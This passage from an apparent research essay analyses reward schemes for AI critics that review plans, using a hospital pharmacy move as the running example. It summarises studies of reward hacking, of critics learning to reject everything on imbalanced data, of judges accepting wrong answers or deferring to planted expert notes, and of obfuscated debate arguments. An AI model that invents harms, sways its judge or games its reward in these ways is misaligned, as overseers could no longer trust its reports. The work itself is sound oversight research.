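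*ProCrit* (2026), which trains a critic to assess answers about whether an image and its text are sarcastic, uses a linear reward rule. The critic gives the answer a score s and receives s − 1 if the answer is right and 1 − s if it is wrong. If the critic assigns probability p to the answer being right, its expected reward is (2p − 1)(s − 1). Its best choice is therefore the highest possible score whenever p is above a half, whether it is 60% or 99% confident. That is harmless if the developer only needs a yes or no, but a board deciding how much to spend on a backup system needs to know how confident the critic is.

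When the score depends on a judge's verdict rather than on the event itself, the critic does best by predicting the verdict. In the running example, a critic that is 95% sure of a claim would report 67.5% (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.95). A developer who knows f and t can convert the reported 67.5% back to 95%.

### Duplicates and split claims

Several critics may report the same harm, and if only the first earns the reward, they will race. According to *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification* (2020), the race to submit first in bug bounties often produces reports that lack essential details. The paper contrasts this with ordinary bug tracking, where developers welcome reports that reproduce a known problem. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) describes a reward that grows over time to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new bugs. Researchers then want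 to submit before their rivals but not too early. A hospital with a fixed moving date would not want a critic to delay a report to earn a larger reward.

AI critics can all file by the same deadline, so they don't have to race to report first. The developer can then merge duplicates and split the reward, but splitting it narrows the range of workable charges. If two critics report the warning gap and each gets 5 for it, the upper limit falls from 20 to 8.3. The lower limit stays at 2.5, because a critic inventing a harm is less likely to match another critic's report and can still expect the full 10. With four critics sharing the reward, the upper limit also falls to 2.5, leaving no range. A developer running many copies of a critic therefore needs a larger total reward or a smaller charge on claims that several copies make independently.

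A single critic can also split one harm into several claims. It could report separately that the warnings will be off on Saturday, that they will be off on Sunday, that nurses won't see them and that doctors won't either. All four claims are true, so a judge that simply counted confirmed claims would reward each one. To avoid this, the judge can reward each claim only for what it adds to the claims already confirmed.

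*Eat Your Precision* (2026) addresses a similar problem in training models to write long answers. The usual reward there is the weighted share of required points that an answer covers, so redundant or false material costs nothing. The paper combines this coverage with precision, the share of the answer's statements that are both correct and necessary, and rewards their weighted harmonic mean. With equal weights that is

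2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

A critic that reports only the warning gap has precision 1 and recall 1/2, and scores 0.67. If it makes the same point three times and the judge counts the repeats as unnecessary, precision drops to 1/3 and the score to 0.4. A critic that reports all four hospital objections, two of them bad, also scores 0.67, while one that reports only the two real ones scores 1. Because this reward includes recall, it is better suited to training on prepared examples than to use in a real board meeting.

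### What to pay when there is nothing to find

An honest critic earns nothing on a sound plan but still bears the cost of searching it. At a charge of 5, a true claim earns 5.5 before that cost. If a search always finds an omission when there is one, searching is worthwhile only if more than 18% of plans have one. A critic would therefore do better not to search when the planner is careful enough to keep its rate of omissions below that level.

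Rewarding a report of "nothing found" has mixed effects. If such a report always earns 1, fabrication becomes less attractive because the critic would give up a guaranteed reward, so the smallest workable charge falls from 2.5 to 1.25. However, the largest workable charge also falls, from 20 to 16.7. The critic can also now collect 1 without reading the plan, so searching is worthwhile only if more than 22% of plans have an omission.

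The developer can fix this by rewarding a report of "nothing found" only when the plan is sound, and penalizing it when the critic has missed an omission. With a penalty of 5, searching is worthwhile once 9.5% of plans have an omission. The reward for sound plans doesn't affect this threshold, because the critic gets it whether or not it searches. That reward discourages fabrication, while the penalty gives the critic a reason to search. To penalize misses, the developer must know what the critic should have found, as with planted omissions.

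*ReCrit* (2026) uses a related scheme for scientific questions, comparing the answer before and after a critic stage. It gives the largest reward for correcting a wrong answer and a smaller one for leaving a right answer alone. The largest penalty is for turning a right answer into a wrong one. Failing to correct a wrong answer brings only a weak penalty, because the model may lack the knowledge. A critic reviewing a hospital's plan may also miss a dangerous omission for that reason, but a weak penalty gives it little incentive to improve.

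### Training critics on correct verdicts

Most of the direct training evidence comes from maths problems with known answers. The researchers rewarded critics for a verdict on the whole answer or for the quality of a revision, so none of it tests rewarding each claim separately. It does show how critics respond to changes in the rewards for reporting a problem and for reporting none.

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, trained a critic to comment on a planner's answer, which the planner then revised. The planner itself didn't learn. In preliminary experiments with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on school-level maths problems, they rewarded the critic in three ways:

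- for a correct revised answer
- for the change in correctness between the original and the revision
- with 1 for a correction, 0.2 for a right answer that stayed right, and nothing otherwise

Critics rewarded for the revised answer's correctness or for the change in correctness became too conservative. They stopped the planner from making right answers wrong but didn't get much better at getting it to fix wrong ones. The two rewards differ only by the original answer's correctness, which the critique can't affect, so it makes sense that they had similar effects. The critic trained with the correction reward was too aggressive. It prompted more repairs, but the planner kept making right answers wrong.

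The filing threshold may explain this. Suppose that urging a change repairs 30% of wrong answers and spoils 30% of right ones. When the reward is for a correct revision, urging a change raises the expected reward only if the answer is more likely wrong than right. Under the correction reward, a spoiled answer lowers the critic's reward by only 0.2, so the threshold drops to a one-in-six chance that the answer is wrong. The planner got about a third of these problems wrong on its own. A critic that can't tell good answers from bad would therefore leave every answer alone under the first reward and object to every answer under the second.

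Xi and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion, that none of the three rewards taught the critic to tell right answers from wrong ones. They instead train the critic in two stages. The first stage rewards only correct verdicts. The second rewards correct revised answers, with a smaller reward for correct verdicts and a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage model. The table gives results for the 3B model on MATH, the set of competition problems mentioned earlier.

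| Training method | Revised answers correct | Critic's verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 36.9% | – |
| CTRL, an earlier method that rewards revisions | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% |
| Second stage only | 47.6% | 79.7% |
| First stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Both stages, but no protection for verdicts in the second | 47.3% | 77.7% |

Verdicts improve much more than answers do. The verdicts may matter more to a board deciding whether to act on an objection.

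In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that a critic can reach a correct verdict but write a useless critique. They first trained a critic to imitate examples from a stronger model. On problems from a 2025 American competition, its verdicts were 80.6% accurate, against 51.8% for the untrained model. Yet its critiques raised the planner's accuracy only from 14.4% to 15.0%. The critic often reached the right verdict through bad reasoning, or gave advice too vague to use.

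They then trained the critic by reinforcement learning with a two-part reward. The critic earns 1 for a correct verdict, including when it passes a sound solution. If it correctly identifies a flawed solution, it also earns a repair reward equal to the share of eight revised attempts that are correct. To save compute, the researchers used only the verdict reward for the first 600 steps and added the repair reward for the next 300. The planner's accuracy rose to 18.5% after the first stage and 21.2% after the second. Running the second stage without the repair reward gave 19.6%, so the repair reward added about 1.6 percentage points.

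The repair reward lets the critic earn more reward on flawed solutions than on sound ones, which slightly favours calling a solution wrong. If half the revisions succeed, the critic does best to call a solution wrong once it is 40% sure, rather than the 50% that would be best without the repair reward. Despite this, the critic trained from a stronger reasoning model became better at locating the step where a solution first went wrong, even though its training used no labels for individual steps. Its average score on a test of this skill was 77.1, compared with 68.8 for the same model before training.

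The mix of training examples can distort a critic as much as the reward does. *Critique to Verify* (Yang, Guo et al., 2025) trained a critic on solutions of which about 75% were wrong, rewarding it for a correct verdict. The critic quickly learned to call nearly everything wrong, which earns the reward about three times out of four without reading the solutions. Using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions solved the problem. A critic trained mostly on sound plans could presumably learn to approve everything.

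A developer who can't balance the examples can adjust the rewards to compensate. The *Second-Order Rollout* experiments tested larger rewards for correct verdicts on whichever kind of answer was rarer. If a quarter of the answers are right, the formula gives 1.4 for passing a right answer and 0.47 for rejecting a wrong one, so a critic that always gives the same verdict earns 0.35 on average, whichever verdict it gives. This raised verdict accuracy from 74.9% to 77.4%, and selecting equal numbers of right and wrong answers raised it to 78.6%.

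A correct verdict doesn't guarantee that the stated reasons are correct. In *Critique to Verify*, the examples used to teach the critic its basic skills all had correct verdicts, and the model that wrote them had seen the right answers. When the researchers checked samples of 30 by hand, they judged the content accurate in only 77–80% of cases. A reward for the verdict alone would have gone to every example, including the inaccurate ones.

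### Paying for repairs

When there is no answer key, a developer can judge an objection by whether it led to a better plan. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* for creative writing and research reports, which are closer to plans than maths problems are. A judge model reads the instructions, the first draft, the critique and the revision. It then gives the critic a reward from 1 to 10 based on whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the writer acted on it and whether that aspect of the draft improved.

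These checks are needed because a draft can improve for reasons unrelated to the critique. On one writing test, first drafts scored 72.33, and revising without a critique raised the score to 73.30. Revisions scored 74.44 with critiques from a critic rewarded only for better revisions, 74.23 with a critic rewarded only for plausible criticism, and 75.11 with the critic trained on the full reward. When the writer received a critique that this last critic had written for a different draft, the score was only 72.88, so the critique's specific content mattered.

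These differences are small, and they shrank after the writer trained on the revisions. The scores were then 75.96 with the full reward and 75.63 with the reward for better revisions. Human readers preferred the full method to an untrained, much larger critic on 35 of 49 prompts, but they didn't compare it with the critics trained on the simpler rewards. A second judge model from another company chose the same best critique for 89.5% of prompts, so the reward is less likely to reflect one model's quirks, although two models can share a mistake.

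Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, apply a similar double check when choosing critiques for training data. They keep a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique itself is relevant and useful. They had found that bad critiques could make a strong model less accurate. On a set of hard science questions, the model got at least one right answer in four attempts 74.8% of the time without a critique and 68.2% of the time with critiques picked because they had misled it before.

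In the hospital example, a reward for repairs would go to a critic whose objection led the planner to keep the old warning system running. This would discourage vague claims that nobody can act on, but it would also favour objections about harms that are easy to fix. A critic that identified an unavoidable danger would earn nothing, even if the board ought to cancel the move because of it. The reward would also depend on the planner's cooperation, since a planner that wanted to hide the problem could ignore a true objection and leave the critic with nothing.

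### Knowing the truth and convincing the judge

In addition to their zero-sum experiments, Kenton and colleagues tested critics that had an incentive to be truthful. They trained these critics on correct answers while keeping the planner fixed. One critic earned its reward when its own assessment of the solution was right, and another when the separate judge model reached the right verdict after reading the critique.

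The critic rewarded for its own assessments learned to classify solutions reasonably well, including new ones. The critic that had to convince the judge improved only slowly. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear signal, or too hard to change. They warn that the two rewards aren't directly comparable, and they didn't study the critiques in detail. The second critic also had a broader task than a zero-sum critic, because it had to defend right answers as well as attack wrong ones.

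A stubborn judge has a low t in the filing rule, so true claims often fail and the critic gains little from learning to make them. A developer with an answer key can avoid this in training by rewarding claims that match the key instead of claims the judge accepts. The critic would then learn to recognise omissions, but it might not learn to explain them in a way a board would accept.

### The four hospital objections under both schemes

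The two schemes give the critic different reasons to file each objection to the pharmacy move. For absolute pay, suppose the judge sets the severity, the warning gap is worth 10, the password resets are worth 1, and any rejected claim loses the critic 5. The judge has the error rates of the moderate judge above, and the critic has already thought of all four objections, so it doesn't need to search.

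| Objection | Effect on zero-sum reward | Average absolute pay |
|---|---|---|
| Warning gap | Rises from 0.25 to 0.75 | 5.5 |
| Password resets | None, unless they change a vote | −0.8 |
| Dozens of deaths | Rises if the larger figure changes more votes | −2 if the judge treats it as false |
| Sale of records | Rises by 0.125, or by 0.375 on the repaired plan | −2 |

Under an absolute reward, the critic does what the board would want here. It reports the warning gap accurately and leaves out the rest, including the trivial password resets. On the repaired plan, it has no incentive to claim that the supplier may sell records, which was its only way to earn anything under a zero-sum reward.

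These figures assume that the judge checks every claim equally well, which is unlikely, since the warning gap is much easier to check than the sale of records. If the judge confirms 70% of false claims about what the supplier may do, inventing a sale of records earns 5.5 on average, as much as reporting the warning gap. A judge with a low overall error rate could still have a high one for claims about the distant future, and the critic would have a strong incentive to specialise in them. The developer could measure the error rate separately for each kind of claim and stop rewarding the kinds where no charge works, but then the critic would also have no incentive to report a real long-term danger it noticed.

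## How the judge checks a claimed harm

The rates at which a judge confirms true claims (t) and false ones (f) depend on how it does the checking. An objection may look like a single statement, but it has five parts to check:

| What the judge has to settle | "Allergy warnings will be off for 36 hours" | "The supplier may sell patient records" |
|---|---|---|
| The fact it rests on | The old system stops at 8 pm on Friday and the new one issues no alerts until 8 am on Sunday | None: the critic cites no contract clause and no earlier sale |
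| The causal step from plan to harm | Without an alert, staff may give a patient a drug that the patient is allergic to | The move gives the supplier the records, and the supplier then sells them |
| Likelihood | Depends on how many dangerous prescriptions the alerts usually stop | "May" fits any probability above zero |
| Severity | A reaction can kill | Serious, if it happened |
| Whether the plan disclosed it | The description does not mention alerts | The description does not mention sales |

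The fabricated objection scores well on severity and disclosure because selling patient records would be serious and the planner did not mention it. Neither point makes a sale more likely. A judge who goes by an overall impression could easily overlook that the objection gives no fact suggesting a sale would happen.

Separating the parts also helps with inflated objections. Suppose the hospital's logs show that alerts stop about four dangerous prescriptions every 36 hours, and that staff would notice three of them unaided. The board should then expect about one patient to receive a dangerous drug. This estimate refutes the claim about dozens of deaths, but the gap in the warnings is still real.

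When the judge confirms a false claim, the false part is usually the one it is worst at checking. Suppose the judge confirms a claim only if all five parts pass, and judges each part correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. A true claim then passes with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%, and a claim with one false part passes with probability 0.05 × 0.95⁴, or 4%. But if the judge can't check the false part and lets it through 70% of the time, the claim passes 57% of the time. If the reward for a confirmed claim is 10, the penalty for a rejected claim must then rise from about 0.4 to about 13 to cancel the expected gain from such a fabrication.

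### When an objection helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic makes a weaker judge's verdicts more accurate. One model played both planner and critic on 976 programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to work out the rule behind a set of coloured grids. The researchers compared this setup with "consultancy", in which the planner argues for its answer and there is no critic.

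The judge was scored by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into one score for right answers and another for wrong answers, then averages the two scores, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The table's last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own.

| Task | Planner and critic (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge checks: consultancy → with critic |
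|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

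The critic helped in three pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. The first gain shrank to 7.3 points under simpler instructions, mainly because the judge's score without a critic rose.

Elasky and colleagues explain the split by the two conditions mentioned earlier, that the critic classifies answers better than the judge does alone and that the judge checks the critic's claims. In the two failed pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once it had a critic. Because both conditions failed together, the experiment can't show which matters more. With only five pairings, the researchers treat their explanation as a hypothesis. The split can't be explained by critics helping whenever a model checks answers better than it produces them, because that was true in every pairing.

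Where the critic helped, the judge approved wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected right answers about as often as before. The critic gave the judge something specific to test, such as an input on which the program fails. These critics were not trained to win and could agree with the planner, so they had little reason to invent flaws.

The critic's opening statement produced the whole gain, and adding rounds of rebuttal left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged in the three successful pairings. This result applies to judging finished answers. Allowing replies can still matter in training, as it did for the weakened judge described earlier.

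*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), an updated account, adds mathematics and gives a less favourable picture of the judges. For the stronger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. The other two pairings with published figures show similar falls, and the researchers suspect that the judges were mostly agreeing with the critic without properly checking. The high checking rates in the table don't contradict this, since they cover only verdicts that turned out correct. The questions may also explain part of the fall, because those that a good critic gets wrong tend to be hard.

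A reader of that account objected that macro-F1 favours a judge who says yes and no about equally often, which could make debate look better than it is. The researchers replied with plain accuracy figures, which showed smaller gains of 7.6 points for the stronger Qwen pairing on code and about 11 points for both puzzle pairings. The same reader argued that a critic who is free to agree is closer to an assistant grader than to an opponent. That description is fair, and it limits what the results can show about critics trained to win.

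The mathematics results also show that the planner's defence can lower the judge's score. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 when it read the answer with no defence, 0.682 with only the planner's defence, and 0.746 with a critic. The critic merely undid the effect of the defence. A hospital board might benefit from reading the plan and noting its own concerns before the planner presents it.

A developer could test whether a critic would help with plans by planting omissions in old plans and comparing how often the critic and the unaided judge find them. If the judge finds them as often alone, the critic probably isn't worth having.

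### Judges that find the evidence and defer anyway

Giving the judge the means to investigate may not stop it from rubber-stamping claims. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges that could run code, query databases and open files to see whether another AI agent had completed a task. After each judge gave a verdict, the researchers added one sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. This overturned up to 40% of the correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the kind of task.

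In one task, which was to move a database, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived and passed the work. When the note described the work as a failure, the judge confirmed the same 200 rows but failed the work. This was the typical mistake of the two Claude judges. In 67–75% of their harmful reversals, they investigated, reached the right conclusion in their own words and then gave the expert's verdict instead. They reversed themselves more often in the cases where they had investigated more. The two open-weight judges showed the opposite pattern, and more of their mistakes came from stopping early or inventing evidence.

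The judge was swayed far more when the note asserted that a fault existed than when it asked the judge to check for one, and "definitely" swayed it more than "might". False claims of failure did more damage than false claims of success on four of the five sets of tasks, which is a problem for a judge that constantly reads objections. The exception was a set of software repairs that came with passing tests. Brown and colleagues suspect that a passing test makes it harder to talk a judge out of a correct approval.

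A one-line instruction not to rely on earlier reviews cut the rate of harmful reversals from 18% to 5% for one of the Claude judges. The share of wrong verdicts that the note happened to correct also fell, from 30% to 12%. The researchers wrote the instruction knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it would probably work less well against a kind they hadn't anticipated.

Unlike the notes, a critic's objection gives reasons, which could make deference either better or worse. Still, the results suggest turning each objection into a neutral question before the judge sees it. "Will any system issue allergy alerts between Friday evening and Sunday morning?" should sway a judge less than an expert's announcement that the plan is dangerous. The critic's stated confidence can go to whoever calculates its reward rather than to the judge.

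Checking an AI system's work can also make people more confident in wrong answers. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after they read it and again after the research. Both increases occurred even when the answer was wrong, though they were smaller.

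Half the participants also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research. The lists didn't help. Participants who had them got 73% of the answers right, compared with 74% for the others. Specialists reviewed the lists for cases where GPT-4 had answered wrongly, and thought only 39% of the listed questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Several participants said they had found nothing to contradict GPT-4 and took this as support.

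A board member could make that mistake about the plan or about an objection to it. A search for evidence that the supplier will not sell records would probably find nothing, which would leave the accusation unrefuted. However, these participants weren't specialists, and a hospital pharmacist checking the schedule would know where to look.

A judge's error rates can also rise as the model it judges learns. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics with a fixed AI judge as the only source of reward. The share of the smallest model's wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 27% to 86% with a 3-billion-parameter judge, and from 16% to 47% with a 7-billion-parameter judge. The judges accepted more answers over time, but accuracy on new problems did not detectably improve. One wrong answer that the larger judge accepted was correct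 until the last line, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

These models answered questions rather than criticising plans, and they were far smaller than current systems. But if f rose like this for a critic rewarded for confirmed claims, a penalty set at the start of training would soon be too low. At a reward of 10, the smallest workable penalty would rise from 3.6 to 61 with the smaller judge and from 1.9 to 8.9 with the larger one.

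### Cases too long to check

Some arguments are too long for even a careful judge to evaluate. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, describe debates about physics questions in front of human judges. The dishonest side could often build a long argument with a fatal error that nobody could locate, even though both sides knew the conclusion was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

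Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. A quick test proves that the number has factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater can still pick a number X and argue that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it, and therefore none at all. One of these claims must be false, but the opponent can't tell which. If it could, it could keep narrowing the range until it found a factor.

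The same approach works in ordinary language. The debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if its answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if its answer were wrong. It then supports that claim with another chosen the same way, and repeats the process. After enough repetitions, a debater with a wrong answer usually has several false claims that are hard to expose and that together support its answer.

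The planner could defend the hospital move by listing 200 kinds of prescription and arguing for each one that staff will catch an allergy without the alert. Accidents at other hospitals might give the critic good reason to think that at least one of these arguments is wrong, without showing which. If only one is wrong and the board checks ten at random, it has a 5% chance of finding the error. The board would usually see ten arguments that hold up and a critic insisting that there must be a mistake somewhere. It could see the same thing when the planner's case is honest, because an honest case can be just as long.

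Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a way for the critic to win without locating the error. The planner acts as the "prover" and the critic as the "estimator":

1. The planner splits its claim into a few subclaims.
2. The critic estimates the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The planner picks one subclaim and says whether the critic's estimate is too high, too low or about right.
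4. They repeat the process on that subclaim, and after a fixed number of rounds they reach a claim simple enough for a human to judge.

If the critic's estimate is wrong in the direction the planner named, the planner gains an amount that depends on the size of the error, and the critic loses the same amount. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The critic can give each a 90% chance of being true. The one the planner picks is probably true, so the critic is off by only a tenth. If the planner hides the error again in the next round, the critic will be off by at most a hundredth. The planner therefore gains very little from an obfuscated argument.

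Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest planner with a suitable argument can win against any critic, and that a critic can match a dishonest planner on average without needing much more computing power. The honest planner must know the answers to its own subclaims, and its argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims can't easily overturn the conclusion. A number ρ measures this stability. If each subclaim has a probability of at most δ of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρδ.

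For example, suppose two thirds of all studies show that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. If a conclusion needs all its subclaims to be true, ρ equals the number of subclaims. The protocol takes less work than checking everything only when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims, so it wouldn't help an honest planner defend the list of 200 prescriptions. It might help with an argument that relies on several independent safeguards, such as a pharmacist reviewing each order and nurses asking every patient about allergies, if the patients would stay safe even when one safeguard failed.

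The original proof contained an error in its definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected it, and the revised version appeared in July 2026.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) explains the protocol more plainly, and the discussion below it raises further limits. Barnes praised the mathematics but said the protocol doesn't solve the examples she and Christiano had started from, because an honest argument that is long and fragile still loses. Irving added that the critic has to know what the planner knows, and that a much stronger planner could use arguments the critic can't answer. He also accepted that a systematic bias in the human judge could break the method. The results on deference suggest this is a real concern, and nobody has yet shown that the protocol works in training on plans.

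### Who has to prove what

Whoever plays the prover bears the burden of proof. If the planner has to prove that its plan is safe, the protocol will reject some sound plans whose safety depends on a long chain of reasoning. If the critic has to prove harm instead, the protocol will miss some harms that are real but complicated.

Ordinary review involves the same choice about who has the burden of proof. If the planner has to disprove every objection, the critic can block the hospital's move by saying that the supplier "may" sell records. But a critic that has to prove everything may be unable to show how often the alerts prevent an accident, because only the hospital has the logs.

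Splitting the burden of proof could avoid the worst problems of placing it all on either side, because each side would have to prove what it can most easily find out. The critic would have to establish the fact behind the claimed harm and explain how it leads to that harm. The planner would then have to show that a safeguard makes the harm unlikely, or point to the sentence that disclosed it.

A board can require the critic to attach several things to each objection:

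- the passage in the plan, schedule or contract that establishes the fact
- the steps that lead from this fact to the harm
- a probability, with a time period
- a test that would show the objection to be false

For the warning gap, the critic could cite the supplier's schedule and suggest asking an engineer whether any system will issue alerts during the gap. It would have nothing to cite for the sale of records. A simple program can check whether quoted passages exist, which removes the made-up quotations that critics produced in training.

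Critics should also have to commit to what they mean. Debaters used vague wording and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so Barnes and Christiano saved a copy of the debater at the moment it made a statement. The opponent could question this copy, which had no access to the rest of the debate. If one copy of a critic explains "may" as a 1% chance and another as 60%, the judge has good reason to distrust the objection. This method exposes vagueness and contradictions, but it won't find a hidden error in a long argument.

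Requiring evidence can exclude a true suspicion about the supplier's intentions, because there may be no document to support it. The board could let the critic file such suspicions on a separate list that carries no reward or penalty. Requiring evidence is also not enough to stop a judge from deferring. When Brown and colleagues made a judge cite a specific observation for each requirement of the task, harmful reversals fell only from 18% to 16%.

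### Random audits

Checking every claim thoroughly may cost too much. The board could instead pay for claims when the critic files them and investigate only a random share q. Suppose a false claim gains the critic g, and the critic pays a penalty P if an audit exposes the claim. Lying then earns g − qP on average, so it loses money only if

P > g/q.

For a gain of 10, the penalty must be above 20 if the board audits half the claims, above 100 if it audits a tenth, and above 1,000 if it audits one in a hundred. If the critic also has to return the gain, the threshold falls to g(1 − q)/q, where g is the gain and q is the audit rate. At an audit rate of a tenth, that is 90.

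Auditors also make mistakes. Suppose the audit rate is 10% and the auditor has the error rates of the moderate judge from the previous section, who confirms 20% of false claims and 70% of true ones. The critic is then punished for only 80% of audited false claims, so the penalty must be above 10 ÷ (0.1 × 0.8) = 125 to make lying unprofitable. The critic is also punished for 30% of audited true claims. If finding a true claim costs 1, the penalty must be below 9 ÷ (0.1 × 0.3) = 300, or an honest critic will lose money as well.

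Both limits rise in proportion as audits become rarer, so in theory the board could audit very few claims and threaten a very large penalty. This works less well in training, because the critic learns only from penalties it has actually received. If one claim in a hundred is audited, a critic that files 50 false claims has a 61% chance of receiving no penalty, and training will have rewarded it for filing them.

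The critic must not be able to influence which claims the board audits. Della Penna points out in *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) that a dishonest adviser would otherwise lie only where audits are rare. If the board audits claims about the distant future less often because they are expensive to investigate, it needs a larger penalty for false ones.

### Keeping the critic's report out of its own marking

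Della Penna's main proposal separates two decisions that a judge usually makes together: what to do about the plan, and whether the critic's claim was right. The second decision produces the label that sets the critic's reward. The critic's report should influence the first decision, since that is its purpose, but not the label, because otherwise the critic could raise its reward by persuading the judge.

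At the hospital, the board would read the objection and decide whether to postpone the move. A separate evaluator would determine whether the warnings would have gone off, using the supplier's documents, tests of the system or an independent audit. The evaluator could see the board's record and the question to be settled, but not the critic's argument or summary. Using separate AI calls for the decision and the evaluation isn't enough if the second call still receives the critic's report.

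Some influence will usually leak through, and Della Penna calculates how much the scheme can tolerate. Honest reporting is the critic's best choice if

γ > D + 2Lε.

- γ is the smallest amount by which honesty out-earns any dishonest report when the label is free of the critic's influence.
- D is the most the critic could gain from swaying the decision itself, for instance if it also benefits when the board rejects the plan.
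- L is the most that the critic's pay for a given report can vary with the label.
- ε is the leakage, the largest difference in the probability of any result between the actual marking process and one that the critic can't influence.

The factor of 2 appears because leakage can lower an honest critic's reward by up to Lε through unfair marking and can also raise a dishonest critic's reward by up to Lε.

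Suppose a confirmed claim earns 10 and a rejected one loses 5, so L is 15, and the evaluator has the moderate judge's error rates. Inventing a claim then loses 2 on average, and withholding a true one forgoes 5.5. If these are the only ways to be dishonest, γ is the smaller figure, 2. With D at 0.5 and a leakage of 0.03, the right-hand side is 0.5 + 2 × 15 × 0.03 = 1.4, which is below γ, so the guarantee of honesty holds. If leakage rises to 0.08, the right-hand side becomes 2.9, which exceeds γ, and the guarantee fails.

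Raising the critic's pay helps only when the leakage is small. At a leakage of 0.06, the right-hand side is 2.3, slightly above γ. Tripling all payments raises γ from 2 to 6 but the right-hand side only to 5.9, because D stays the same. At a leakage of 0.08, 2Lε alone is 2.4, which exceeds γ, and both grow in proportion to the payments, so no increase is enough. Sending a random share of claims to a process that the critic can't influence would help. If the board did this for 40% of claims, the leakage would fall from 0.08 to 0.048 and the right-hand side to 1.94, just below γ.

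Della Penna's results are theoretical and hard to apply to omissions, because a useful critic raises a question that nobody else had thought of. The evaluator has to hear the question to settle it, and the question may suggest the answer. The experiments by Brown and colleagues are encouraging, since a request to check something affected judges far less than a claim that it was true.

The evaluator also needs a source of truth, and one option is to compare the critic with other critics. Suppose each critic is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, and earns 1 for agreeing with the majority of the rest. With two other critics, an honest critic earns 0.16 more on average than one that lies, and this advantage approaches 0.4 as the number of critics grows. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and if only one critic noticed the gap in the warnings, it would be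 marked wrong for disagreeing with the others. The evaluator could settle the question by observing what happens to the alerts, but only if the hospital goes ahead with the move.

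## Harms that are never observed because the plan was stopped

Suppose the hospital's board settles objections by waiting to see what happens. It must go ahead with the move to learn whether the allergy warnings go off and whether anybody is hurt. If it believes the critic and cancels, the supplier's schedule may still show that the alerts would have lapsed, but no document can show how many patients would have received a dangerous drug, or whether the supplier would have sold their records.

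The board then has to decide how to reward an objection it can no longer test. If it assumes the harm would have occurred, the critic earns the full reward for any claim frightening enough to stop the plan. Assuming the harm would not have occurred penalizes the critic for objections that worked. Giving neither a reward nor a penalty weakens the incentives in both directions. Suppose the critic earns 10 if the harm appears and loses 5 if it doesn't, finding a real harm takes effort worth 1, and a real harm always appears if the plan runs.

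| Chance that the objection stops the plan | Average gain from a true objection | Average gain from a fabricated one |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | −5 |
| 50% | 4 | −2.5 |
| 90% | 0 | −0.5 |
| 100% | −1 | 0 |

If the chance that a warning stops the plan is above about 93%, the critic does better by inventing a harm than by finding a real one. A very persuasive critic therefore risks the least by lying. A critic with a true objection also has a strange incentive, because it earns its reward of 10 only if the board hears the warning and goes ahead with the plan anyway.

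Amending the plan instead of stopping it can also hide whether the predicted harm would have happened. If the critic says that the supplier may sell records, the planner might add a contract clause forbidding sales. If no sale follows, either the clause worked or the supplier was never going to sell the records. Rewarding the critic for repairs doesn't solve this problem, because it can earn the reward even when the original plan would not have caused the harm.

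### Why paying for accuracy isn't enough

One response is to ask the critic for probabilities and reward it for accuracy, using a scoring rule like the quadratic one described earlier. Another common choice is the logarithmic rule, where the score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster that gave rain a 90% chance scores −0.11 if it rains and −2.30 if it doesn't. Both rules are strictly proper, meaning a forecaster that can't influence the event gets the best expected score only by reporting its real belief.

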